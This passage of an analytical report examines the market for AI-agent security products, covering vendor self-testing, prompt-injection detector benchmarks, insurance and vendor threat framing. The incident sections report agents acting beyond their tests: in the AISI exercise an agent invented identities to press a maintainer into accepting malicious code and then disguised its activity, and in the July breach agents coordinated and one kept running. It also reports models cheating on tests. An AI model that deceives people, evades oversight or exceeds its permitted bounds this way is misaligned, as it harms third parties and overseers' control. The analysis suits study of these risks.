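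VectorCertain ran the test itself. It generated the scenarios with Anthropic's Claude and credits the results to "VectorCertain Internal". The frameworks it lists as validation include a formula for confidence intervals and a test method published by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. VectorCertain applied that method to its own product, and it states near the end of the release that the result is not an official MITRE score. The release does not name anyone outside the company who repeated the 831 attempts.

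VectorCertain's reported false-positive rate is also flattering. The test had 1,000 scenarios, of which 831 were escape attempts and 169 were legitimate operations. SecureAgent wrongly flagged six of the legitimate operations. The company divides those six by all 1,000 scenarios to get a rate of 0.60%, but only legitimate operations can produce false positives, so the rate is 3.6%. A careful reader can work this out, because the release also gives the share of legitimate operations that SecureAgent correctly allowed, which is 96.4%.

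Even if genuine, a result of 831 out of 831 shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 0.36%, or one in 277, for attacks like those in the test. An agent that makes thousands of attempts, as in the Hugging Face breach, could still get through.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which brings together security vendors and test labs, now has rules for such tests. Staff from both vendors and labs wrote the June draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), and AMTSO (2026) announced in September that it had approved the guidelines. Under the draft, an attack normally counts only if it succeeds when the product is switched off. VectorCertain does not describe testing the attacks with its product off, so some of its 831 attempts might have failed without the product.

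The draft also gives a product no credit when the AI model itself refuses to do the harmful thing. Suppose a tester launches 100 attacks, the model refuses 80 of them, and the product blocks 15 of the other 20. Together they stop 95% of the attacks, but the product stops only 75% of those the model didn't refuse. It is hard to separate the model's refusals from the product's effect. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) is named for the shares of refusals that could be credited to a guardrail, depending on how the researchers set up the test.

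Other sellers' tests have a similar weakness. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* compares DKnownAI Guard with "three competing products" from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera, and ranks DKnownAI Guard first. It caught 96.5% of the threats but also flagged nearly one in ten harmless inputs. Adversa AI describes its *AIRQ* (2026) rating of more than 100 agents as independent, although it is itself a security company. The products may still be good, since the maker of a strong product would also want to publish a high score, but a buyer can't learn much from a test designed by the winning product's maker.

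### What independent tests found

Most of the independent evidence concerns prompt-injection detectors, small programs that screen what an agent is about to read and discard anything that looks like a hidden instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 of them, starting from the most downloaded, on three tests. For the first two, Liu replayed the correct sequence of actions for tasks from AgentDojo (office work, travel and banking) and τ-bench (customer service), recorded everything the agent would have read, and planted attacks in some of it. The third test, BIPIA, is an older benchmark of e-mails, tables and code that people often use to compare detectors.

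A detector can catch every attack by flagging everything, so Liu set each detector to flag only 1% of harmless material before measuring how many attacks it caught. The last column of the table uses the detectors' default settings instead.

| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
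| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version, from Meta) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% |

A buyer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have got a detector that missed almost every attack on AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, the rankings on those two tests had almost no correlation (0.01, where 1 means identical rankings). Even the rankings on the two sets of agent tasks correlated only weakly, at 0.28. Liu attributes the difference to training. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, whereas Horizon-Labs' detector was trained on material that resembled what agents read and shared no data with any of the tests.

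These results support Grigg more than Akerlof, because a buyer could end up with the wrong detector without anyone hiding anything. PIGuard's developers had an honest reason to believe their product worked, and Liu cites a 2025 outside evaluation that also found it effective, based on BIPIA.

False alarms were more predictable, as a detector that raised many on AgentDojo usually raised many on τ-bench too. This could lead vendors to focus too much on reducing false alarms, because customers notice and complain about every interrupted task but notice few of the missed attacks.

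Two other studies support this. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that LLM Guard, an established tool, did well on a standard benchmark and much worse on harder material. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the two detectors built specifically for prompt injection wrongly blocked 38% and 47% of harmless inputs that touched on security. Two general safety filters blocked only 15% and 18% of these inputs but missed far more attacks.

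This evidence covers one layer of containment and mostly free software. Liu did not test closed commercial products, and Protect AI presumably had more to sell than the old free detector in the table. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who studied a particular detector would do better against it, so Liu treats the catch rates as upper limits.

Commercial labs have been slower to publish results. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios for testing AI-security products, in a programme that no vendor commissioned. AMTSO's register lists a start date of 4 April 2026 and a planned publication date of 20 July, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. NSS Labs, another tester, has announced its own framework.

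Buyers of containment products lack the kind of comparison that SecureIQLab has made for cloud firewalls, an older product. In March 2026, SecureIQLab reported a gap of 62 percentage points between the best and worst of 12 firewalls that had been on the market for years. BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* gives a smaller gap, but either one is large. Palo Alto Networks scored high, and its marketing page, *SecureIQLab Report*, says the company "dominates testing". SecureIQLab sells vendors reprints and the right to display its badge, so it earns more from vendors that are pleased with their results, even when no vendor paid for the test.

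### Assurance firms and who checks them

A buyer that can't test a product could hire someone who can. AI assurance companies measure and evaluate AI systems and report on whether they deserve trust. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, but only 84 of them specialise in assurance, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). That paper also cites an earlier survey in which just 37% of self-described algorithm auditors had ever taken part in an audit.

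The government describes the quality of what these firms sell as "currently unclear". It also found that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance. The roadmap does not say that "none of the 500 firms has accreditation", though people sometimes shorten the finding to that.

The position has improved since then. In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it had become the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. ISOQAR and LRQA have followed, and UKAS had 19 certifiers in its first two groups of applicants. UKAS has also accredited the certificates that PECB, a training and certification company, issues to people who audit AI management systems. Still, these are a handful of organisations in a market of more than 500. The standard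 also concerns how a company manages AI, so a vendor with excellent paperwork could pass even if agents can escape its sandbox.

Better auditors would also need more access. Assurance firms told the government that clients often withhold information about their systems because they fear exposing trade secrets or creating new security risks.

### What it costs to fake a good product

A signal separates strong products from weak ones only if faking it costs a weak seller more than the seller would gain. In the earlier example, a weak seller that passes for a strong one can charge each customer $12,000 a year instead of $3,000, so faking a signal is profitable if it costs less than the extra $9,000 per customer per year.

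**Warranties.** Suppose the strong seller promises $100,000 to any customer who suffers a breach. With a 1% chance of a breach each year, the promise costs it $1,000 per customer per year, leaving a profit of $3,000. The same promise would cost the weak seller $10,000, so it would earn more by selling its product honestly at the lower price. Warranties would signal quality well if sellers knew their own breach rates.

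The small print can undo this guarantee. If sellers cap their liability at one year's fees, as model developers commonly do, a weak seller's expected cost falls to $1,200 and faking becomes very profitable. Faking also becomes profitable if customers can prove that the product was at fault in only one breach out of five. A start-up with little money can promise $100,000 to every customer, knowing that it would go bankrupt before it paid. Even an honest seller with 1,000 customers would owe $100 million if a single flaw hit them all at once.

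A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Suppose both sellers offer $50,000 for each way out of the sandbox, and researchers find one a year in the strong product and ten in the weak one. The weak seller pays $500,000, but with 100 customers it gains $900,000 by passing its product off as strong. Its gain grows with the number of customers and the bounty payments don't, so the payments alone won't stop a large seller from faking. Publishing every finding would stop it, because customers could then count the flaws. A weak seller can also avoid the $500,000 by offering tiny rewards or excluding the parts of its product most likely to break. But a seller that pays for ten flaws and fixes them does end up with a better product.

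**Incident records.** A bad seller can keep an empty incident record by staying quiet about breaches or not looking for them. A detailed account of a failure is more informative because it shows that the company can detect a breach and work out what happened, as Hugging Face did in July. But a vendor that publishes its failures looks worse than a rival that hides them, so candid companies lose business unless every vendor has to report. Buyers would also need to know how much each product was used, because ten incidents in two billion sandboxes is a better record than one in a thousand.

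*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) recommends independent audits to narrow the gap between what buyers and sellers know. An audit of a vendor's management costs a weak seller about as much as a strong one, so it doesn't help buyers tell them apart. A test in which skilled outsiders attack the product is much harder to fake, provided the results are published even if they are bad. If the vendor can withhold a bad result, it can just pay for another test, perhaps from a more lenient lab.

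Testers also need some protection from liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of the leading model developers, warns that auditors may face liability out of proportion to their fees, which could leave the work to firms with little to lose. Both it and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) propose an accreditation programme for auditors. Trout works for a company that sells insurance for AI agents and would benefit from audits that insurers can rely on.

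A deployer could also test the product. Liu recommends using the agent's own traffic and has published the code behind the comparison. Such a test would give a good estimate of false alarms and a rougher one of missed attacks. For the team of ten developers described earlier, a week of one engineer's time would cost $4,000, a third of its annual spending on security subscriptions. Unless the team published its results, every other buyer of the same product would have to spend that money again.

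## Do sellers shape how the threat is described?

Deployers deciding how much containment to buy have to judge both the danger and the products, and they learn much of what they know about the danger from the companies selling the products. These security vendors employ many of the people who understand attacks best, but they also earn more when buyers are worried.

Critics of vendors claim that they exaggerate the danger, choose which dangers get discussed, and name the product categories that buyers then think in. Any of these claims can be true without the others. A vendor's report can describe one attack accurately and still give a misleading picture of attacks in general, because the vendor chose which attack to write about.

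Researchers have studied exaggeration and omission in older security markets using surveys and large collections of reports. The evidence on agents is newer and consists mostly of prominent cases, which can show that a kind of framing happens but not how common it is.

### How loss figures grow

Most estimates of the cost of cybercrime come from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains why such surveys tend to produce figures that are too high.

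A few victims suffer most of the losses, so even a survey with a representative sample can give a poor picture of the losses. In a 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, the median victim lost $200 but the average was $857. If losses follow the kind of distribution that economists use for wealth, that gap means 1% of victims account for 59% of the money. An earlier Gartner survey of 4,000 people found about 128 victims, so 1% of them was roughly one person.

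Mistakes also push the estimate upward, because a respondent can't report a loss below zero but can report one that is far too large. If 1,000 respondents stand for 200 million people, each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, and a single claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion. The FTC discarded two of the nearly 5,000 answers to its 2006 survey of identity theft because they didn't fit the definition or the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total.

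Threat estimates can vary widely even when no vendor is dishonest. The FTC sells nothing, yet its estimates of identity theft losses went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Vendors can still choose which figure to repeat, though they don't always choose the largest. Florêncio and Herley quote public estimates of cybercrime that range from $560 million to $1 trillion, and the lowest came from someone at Cisco, which sells security equipment.

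Surveys of losses from agents will have the same weaknesses, probably in a worse form, because few companies have had a serious loss. If a vendor surveys 500 deployers and scales the result up to 50,000, one respondent who reports a near miss as a $20 million loss adds $2 billion to the estimated total. Florêncio and Herley suggest ignoring any survey that doesn't disclose its method or that gives an average without a median, and a buyer can check for both in a minute.

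A threat figure can be unreliable even when it carries a university's name. In 2025, researchers from MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, published a working paper called *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The paper examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks and concluded that AI drove roughly 80% of them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that it even included Emotet, malware that had been gone for years. MIT took the paper off its website in November 2025, and the researchers said they were working on a new version. The withdrawal doesn't show that Safe Security's commercial interest caused the error. But the figure had circulated for months under MIT's name, which made it more useful to a vendor than a figure the vendor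 published alone.

Exaggeration can sometimes benefit society. In the earlier worked example, a company that correctly put the chance of a breach at 10% would spend about $21,600 on containment, which is too little for everyone else. If a vendor persuaded it that the chance was 20%, it would spend about $34,700, and the total expected cost to everyone would fall from $148,100 to about $124,200. If the company thought a breach was certain, it would spend $90,000, and the total would still fall, to $130,000, though the company's own expected cost would nearly double. Fear can therefore make up for some of a company's neglect of outsiders, provided that the money goes on something that protects them, which depends on which dangers the vendor has been talking about.

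### Which victims get a report

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, collected the available public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial security firms and 71 from independent research centres. Vendors give these reports away mainly to advertise their paid reports and protection services. A detailed account of a dramatic break-in shows the skill of the vendor's staff, which helps a company that can't easily prove its products work. Maschmeyer and his co-authors therefore expected vendors to neglect attacks on civil society, because activists, journalists and charities can seldom pay for expensive protection, even though they are often targets.

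Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Just eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. By 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had detected infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

A low share proves little, since nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society. A case study of APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors tie to Russian military intelligence, gives a better test. Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns belonged to civil society, second only to governments at 24%. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. Deibert directs Citizen Lab and so has a stake in this comparison, and the study acknowledges that independent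 centres have their own bias towards civil society. But SecureWorks, a commercial firm, had found an even higher civil society share, 36%, in a similar APT28 campaign.

Vendors have a reasonable defence for writing about the attacks their customers face. The security executive Lenny Zeltser told Cybersecurity Dive that a company sometimes has to concentrate on its core mission and the areas it knows best, and that taxpayers should fund government bodies to fill the gap. But vendors' reports can mislead policymakers and researchers who treat them as a representative sample of all attacks.

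With agents, third parties are the people least likely to buy anything. If the same incentives apply, vendors will write mostly about agents that leak or destroy their own deployer's data, and seldom about agents that harm strangers. The story of the gym's waiting list fits this pattern, since it reached the public through coverage of a government agency's warning. One story is weak evidence, and the Hugging Face breach got enormous attention even though the victim was an outsider. But Hugging Face was a well-known company with security staff and a blog, and its attacker was famous, which made the breach an ideal subject by the standards that Maschmeyer and his co-authors describe.

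If vendors do concentrate on harm to deployers, their exaggerations will benefit society less than the worked example implies. A frightened company would spend more on protecting its own secrets but no more on keeping its agents out of other people's systems. Some controls, such as a sandbox with a restricted network connection, do both. An inventory of which agents can read the customer database does much less to protect other people's systems.

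### Is agent risk new?

Vendors disagree about whether agents are a new kind of danger, and their answers tend to suit what they sell. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, a TechRadar opinion article, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Cosgrove has worked as a strategist at Proofpoint, an established seller of e-mail and data security. If the risk comes from excessive access, companies can address it with the kinds of product that established vendors already sell.

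Dan Lahav takes nearly the opposite view. He co-founded Irregular, a young company that tests AI models for security problems, and he called agents "a new form of insider risk", according to Milli Chronicle (2026), a weak source. Liu Yan, the Chinese start-up founder who admitted her customers had no budgets, also stresses that the threat is new. She told Huxiu that established security companies concentrate on firewalls and data leaks and are less alert to dangers arising inside an AI system. Her company has been filing patents in the hope that any larger company building AI-security products will eventually need to work with it.

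Both sides are partly right, and the July breach supports each of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords that people had left in public, which is an old problem with a known remedy. They also left messages for one another and cooperated across separate tests, which a company that only reviews access rights would not have been looking for. Even Lahav's phrase mixes the two, since large companies already have teams and budgets for insider risk. A start-up that wants to be paid this year has good reason to describe a new danger as something its customers already budget for.

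Names can also steer buyers towards one remedy over others. Mehta (2026), in *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point*, presents "runtime containment", or control over what an agent does while it is running, as the new standard for zero trust, the principle that a company's systems should check every request, even from inside its own network. A Forrester analyst popularised the term "zero trust" in 2010, and by 2020 it was established enough for an American government standards agency to publish a definition. Mehta, who co-founded the security company Cequence, is attaching a newer term to a respected one. His article also holds that two competing product categories, identity controls and prompt filters, can't prevent misuse alone.

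He has a point about the filters, given how many attacks the detectors in Liu's tests missed. But the term "runtime containment" may still leave a buyer unsure what is being sold. It could mean a sandbox, a gateway, a monitor or a stop control, and these protect against different things.

Market researchers turn such names into budget lines. Gartner's forecast for "securing AI" has a segment for gateways but none for sandboxes, so a security chief who plans by its headings will have no line for sandboxes. An analyst cited by Maschmeyer and his co-authors says one purpose of public threat reports is to help vendors "position themselves for evaluation by industry market research analysts". The claim that sellers influence names is the hardest of the three to test, because nobody can observe what buyers would have bought under different headings.

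### After the Hugging Face breach

In October 2026 the trade publication CRN asked security executives what businesses should learn from the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) quotes people from GuidePoint, Optiv, Slalom, BDO and Cloud Security Pros, which sell security products, advice or both.

Their main message was that businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. The July breach is poor evidence for this because OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards, so it shows little about how well they work when on. The advice may still be right. Anthropic's own list of gaps in Claude Code's sandbox is much better evidence for it, but a list of default settings is less compelling in a sales pitch.

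Kristin Lowery of Optiv tells clients that rogue behaviour is "a repeatable risk pattern" and not a one-off flaw. This is correct within security testing, where OpenAI, Anthropic and a government tester all found cases. Alspach also mentions disclosures involving models from Meta and Google. It is unclear whether the pattern extends to a company that uses agents to process invoices. The article is more careful than its headline, since Alspach warns readers that the tests differed greatly from ordinary business use.

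The executives also stressed visibility. Lowery called it the largest gap, since many organisations have no reliable list of their agents or of what those agents can reach. That may be true of her clients, but OpenAI knew in July that it was running the tests, so a better inventory would have changed nothing. Better monitoring and clearer authority to stop a test would have helped, but an outside vendor can realistically sell only the monitoring.

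Rocky Giglio, who runs Cloud Security Pros, listed questions a business should ask, including which agents are running, what permissions they have and whether anyone is keeping their logs. His company has built a service that finds agents, sets up their identities and collects their logs. The questions are sensible, and a consultant naturally builds a service around the questions he thinks matter. Giglio also said that the answer was "almost too simple, which is good security practice". A seller trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to say that.

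### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities and has no product to sell. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

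In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

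Several of AISI's decisions made this possible. It gave the agents open internet access, didn't tell them to leave real people alone, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve without going out of bounds, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and concedes that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

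AISI's rate of misbehaviour, one run in 12, measures something different from the one in 47,000 that Anthropic found in its own records. AISI counted attempts, none of which caused any harm that it could find, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real system. AISI's runs were also connected, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. A vendor can truthfully quote AISI's figure to alarm buyers, and a developer can truthfully quote Anthropic's to calm them, but neither figure estimates how often a customer's agent will harm a stranger.

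The report is still useful for checking vendors' claims. AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", which supports the claim that agents bring new dangers. AISI is adding finer control over network access to its own tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and both resemble what containment vendors sell. It recommends ordinary security practice and care with code from outsiders for everyone else. In this case a wary maintainer did what a containment product is meant to do, and AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow.

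Newspapers and magazines are sellers too. Scientific American ran the headline *AI agents went rogue again* above an article that correctly explains that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes. The agents left through a connection that AISI had opened for them. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that sandboxes had failed again and that stronger ones were needed.

AISI has a reason to overstate the threat, because it exists to find dangerous behaviour and would matter less if there were none. It also has a reason to be tactful, because it depends on developers for access to their models, under agreements that Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* describes as voluntary. In its report, AISI admits mistakes that a body seeking only attention could have left out. Its findings also come from more than one exercise. The Next Web's *UK testers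 catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* mentions an earlier AISI finding that every leading model it tested for cheating had cheated, although cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In a dispute in October 2026, a vendor and a developer each described the same event in a way that suited them. The vendor, Cathedral, is a start-up that sells AI-based security tools to the American government and to companies. Its founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's former cost-cutting body. Cathedral entered Anthropic's bug bounty programme and used AI agents to look for a way in.

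*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays Cathedral's account, which the Washington Post had seen in draft. According to that account, the agents got in through flaws in another company's business software, which Anthropic used. They needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the staff chat system. Cathedral wrote that the findings should be "a wake-up call for every company in America".

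Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as much smaller. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contact details and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the models. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

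Anthropic and Cathedral mostly agree on what Cathedral reached, but disagree about what it means and how Cathedral behaved. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting, reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Settling the dispute over Cathedral's conduct would require comparing Anthropic's logs with Cathedral's records.

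The 12-hour figure is accurate but still flattering. It counts only from when the agents turned to the outside software. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Counting from the first attempt gives several days, and the failed attempts are some evidence that part of Anthropic's defences worked.

Cathedral had a lot to gain from a dramatic account. Investors had valued it at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies had recently hired it for security work. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose survey found that most security chiefs expected to spend more. One founder, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in its quarrel with Anthropic. An unnamed senior official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not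 be far behind. The official also disclosed that the administration was working with Cathedral on exercises involving AI, so this comment on Cathedral's report came from one of its customers.

Anthropic had as much reason to play the event down, since it sells AI to companies that trust it with their data and was planning to sell shares to the public. The most useful judgment came from Alex Stamos, the security chief at Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. 凤凰网 reports that he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem, that software from outside suppliers is a hard problem for every company, and that Anthropic could have managed it better. Stamos isn't a complete outsider, because Cognition's coding agents compete with Anthropic's. But an Anthropic employee who had publicly resigned the month before, and who had no security product to sell, had also criticised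 the company for relying on conventional commercial software.

Stamos's reading implies that Anthropic was right about the exaggeration and Cathedral was right about the flaw. It also suggests a more ordinary purchase than the headlines did. The agents in this case were the intruders, acting under human direction, and Anthropic's control over its suppliers failed. A company that responded by buying a sandbox for its own agents would have protected itself against a different threat.

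### "Rogue" agents and the people who run them

Developers sell agents, so they have a stake in how people describe an agent's failures. They market agents as useful and trustworthy workers, so they have a reason to play accidents down. But an accident also shows buyers what the model can do. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators wondered whether the developers' incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools.

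The July breach doesn't look like a stunt by OpenAI. Hugging Face discovered and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. AISI then saw similar behaviour in its own tests, and the breach has brought OpenAI a lawsuit and several subpoenas. But a company can benefit from an accident that it didn't stage. At a security conference in August, OpenAI's researchers warned that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents deliberately. According to Nguyen and colleagues, they advised defenders to "invest more intelligence and effort" than their adversaries in finding their own flaws. The advice may be excellent, but it also serves OpenAI's commercial interests, because OpenAI sells models that could do that work.

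Nguyen and colleagues raise a different objection, to the word "rogue". They argue that calling an agent rogue, autonomous or misaligned makes it sound as if the agent made the decisions, when people at OpenAI had set its goals and limits. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held to account. Their timeline supports this objection. It covers 64 days, from the first warning on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the research model still running. By late June, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and staff who had seen signs of this advised that the test need not stop.

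Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that anyone intended what happened, so a lack of intent doesn't answer their criticism. AISI never told its agent to deceive anyone, and it describes the deception as a by-product of the agent's pursuit of its task. OpenAI did not design its agents to cooperate across tests. But people can be responsible for harm they didn't intend, as a farmer is when his bull gets out through an open gate and causes damage.

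But the model seems to matter as well as the management, so Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they call a model's outputs simply the result of human processes and decisions. In AISI's exercise, agents went out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models, although AISI's staff made the same broad choices about internet access and filters throughout. The difference is less reliable than it looks, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to misbehave in this way. Still, an investigator who looked only at managers' decisions could not explain it.

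How a threat is described affects what people buy. If the fault lies in the model, a deployer should wait for a better model or put a stronger barrier around the one it has. If the fault lies in management, the deployer needs someone with the authority and incentive to stop the work, which takes staff time and earns vendors little. AISI's report gives both explanations, describing an agent that searched persistently for a way through and then listing AISI's own mistakes.

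Anthropic's response to that report leaned the other way. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's call for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate "increasingly capable AI agents" safely. That call is fair, since AISI had chosen the test conditions, but the company also treated the agent's capability as the cause and the evaluation as what needs fixing, and said little about why its model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.

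OpenAI has since made its own vocabulary official. Huxiu reports that on 16 September the company introduced a framework for reporting cases of model "misalignment", aiming to replace occasional disclosures with regular ones and eventually agree a common standard with other companies and regulators. Regular disclosure would give buyers information about agents that doesn't come from a containment vendor. But if the reports cover only what models did, they will leave out decisions such as letting the test run in June.

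## Will insurers cover harm done by agents?

Under developers' standard contracts, deployers bear most of the cost of an agent's accidents, so it matters to them whether an insurer will cover some of it. To decide whether to pay, the insurer needs to know what the agent did and what the people running it had decided. It also has to apply a policy that probably predates agents.

Most insurance for agents is now silent coverage, meaning that the policies neither name nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues estimated that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. The estimate is rough because insurers seldom record which policyholders use agents or which claims involve them. Insurers also haven't charged for the risk.

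### One loss, three policies

Suppose a maintenance company uses an agent to manage refrigeration in its clients' warehouses. The agent misreads a service schedule, turns off the cooling in one room of a client's warehouse and deletes the warehouse's temperature records. Food worth $300,000 spoils. The client spends $50,000 restoring the records, and because it can't show in time that its other rooms stayed cold, it loses a contract worth $150,000. The client claims $500,000 from the maintenance company, which has three insurance policies.

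General liability insurance covers injuries, damage to property, and a group of harms such as libel that insurers call personal and advertising injury. If an agent turns off the cooling and food spoils, the food counts as damaged property. Unless the policy mentions AI, the insurer will probably have to pay for the food, as it would if an employee had turned off the cooling. Damage to electronic records is a harder case, because the standard American policy doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property.

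Cyber insurance mainly covers break-ins, data breaches and fraud. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes it as currently the most stable source of cover for AI risks. If an attacker had hijacked the agent with a hidden instruction, the cyber insurer would probably accept that as unauthorised access and pay for the records. But this agent had permission for everything it did, so the insurer could argue that no cyber incident took place. Whether the claim succeeds would depend on the policy's wording. At a conference in June, Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association, a London trade body, said that common clauses in cyber policies may cover AI losses unintentionally (Insurance Times, 2026).

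Professional liability insurance covers clients' financial losses from negligent work, so it is the best fit for the lost contract. It may cover the records too. However, Fenwick notes that some insurers now refuse to cover errors in an AI system's output.

| Part of the loss | Most likely policy | If the policy doesn't mention AI | If the insurer has added a broad AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
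| Spoiled food, $300,000 | General liability | Insurer probably pays | Insurer doesn't pay |
| Restoring records, $50,000 | Cyber | Insurer probably pays if an attacker was involved; otherwise doubtful | Insurer doesn't pay |
| Lost contract, $150,000 | Professional liability | Insurer probably pays if the work was negligent | Insurer doesn't pay |

With silent coverage, the maintenance company could expect about $450,000 towards the claim. If its general and professional liability insurers both added exclusions at renewal, it could expect nothing, even though it would still have three policies.

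Silent coverage also makes disputes more likely. Fenwick points out that insurers usually look at the legal nature of a claim rather than the technology involved, so the outcome can depend on how the client's lawyers describe the accident. Each of the three insurers has a reason to describe the accident as one that another insurer covers.

Affirmative coverage expressly names the AI losses a policy covers, which settles in advance whether the policy applies to AI at all. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the insurer CFC is among those adding such wording to professional and cyber policies. The insurer and policyholder can still disagree about whether the agent, a faulty sensor or a badly written schedule caused the loss.

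### The January 2026 exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most American insurers use. In January 2026 it issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that insurers had asked for them.

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
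|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm from goods sold or work finished) | Injury and property damage |

CG 40 47 would remove the maintenance company's $300,000 for the food. CG 40 48 would leave it in place, since nobody was libelled.

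The forms define generative AI broadly. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) includes any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text or code. The agent in the cold store did its damage by turning something off, but it fits the definition because the language model it runs on can also write. Trout and colleagues object that this groups simple chatbots with agents that plan and act, though the two carry very different risks. The wording could also exclude damage caused by an employee who followed a chatbot's bad advice on servicing the cooling. Courts had yet to decide a leading case on the exclusions by July, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

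The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", and even to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-made content from someone else. A company that has never bought an AI product could therefore lose cover because a supplier used one.

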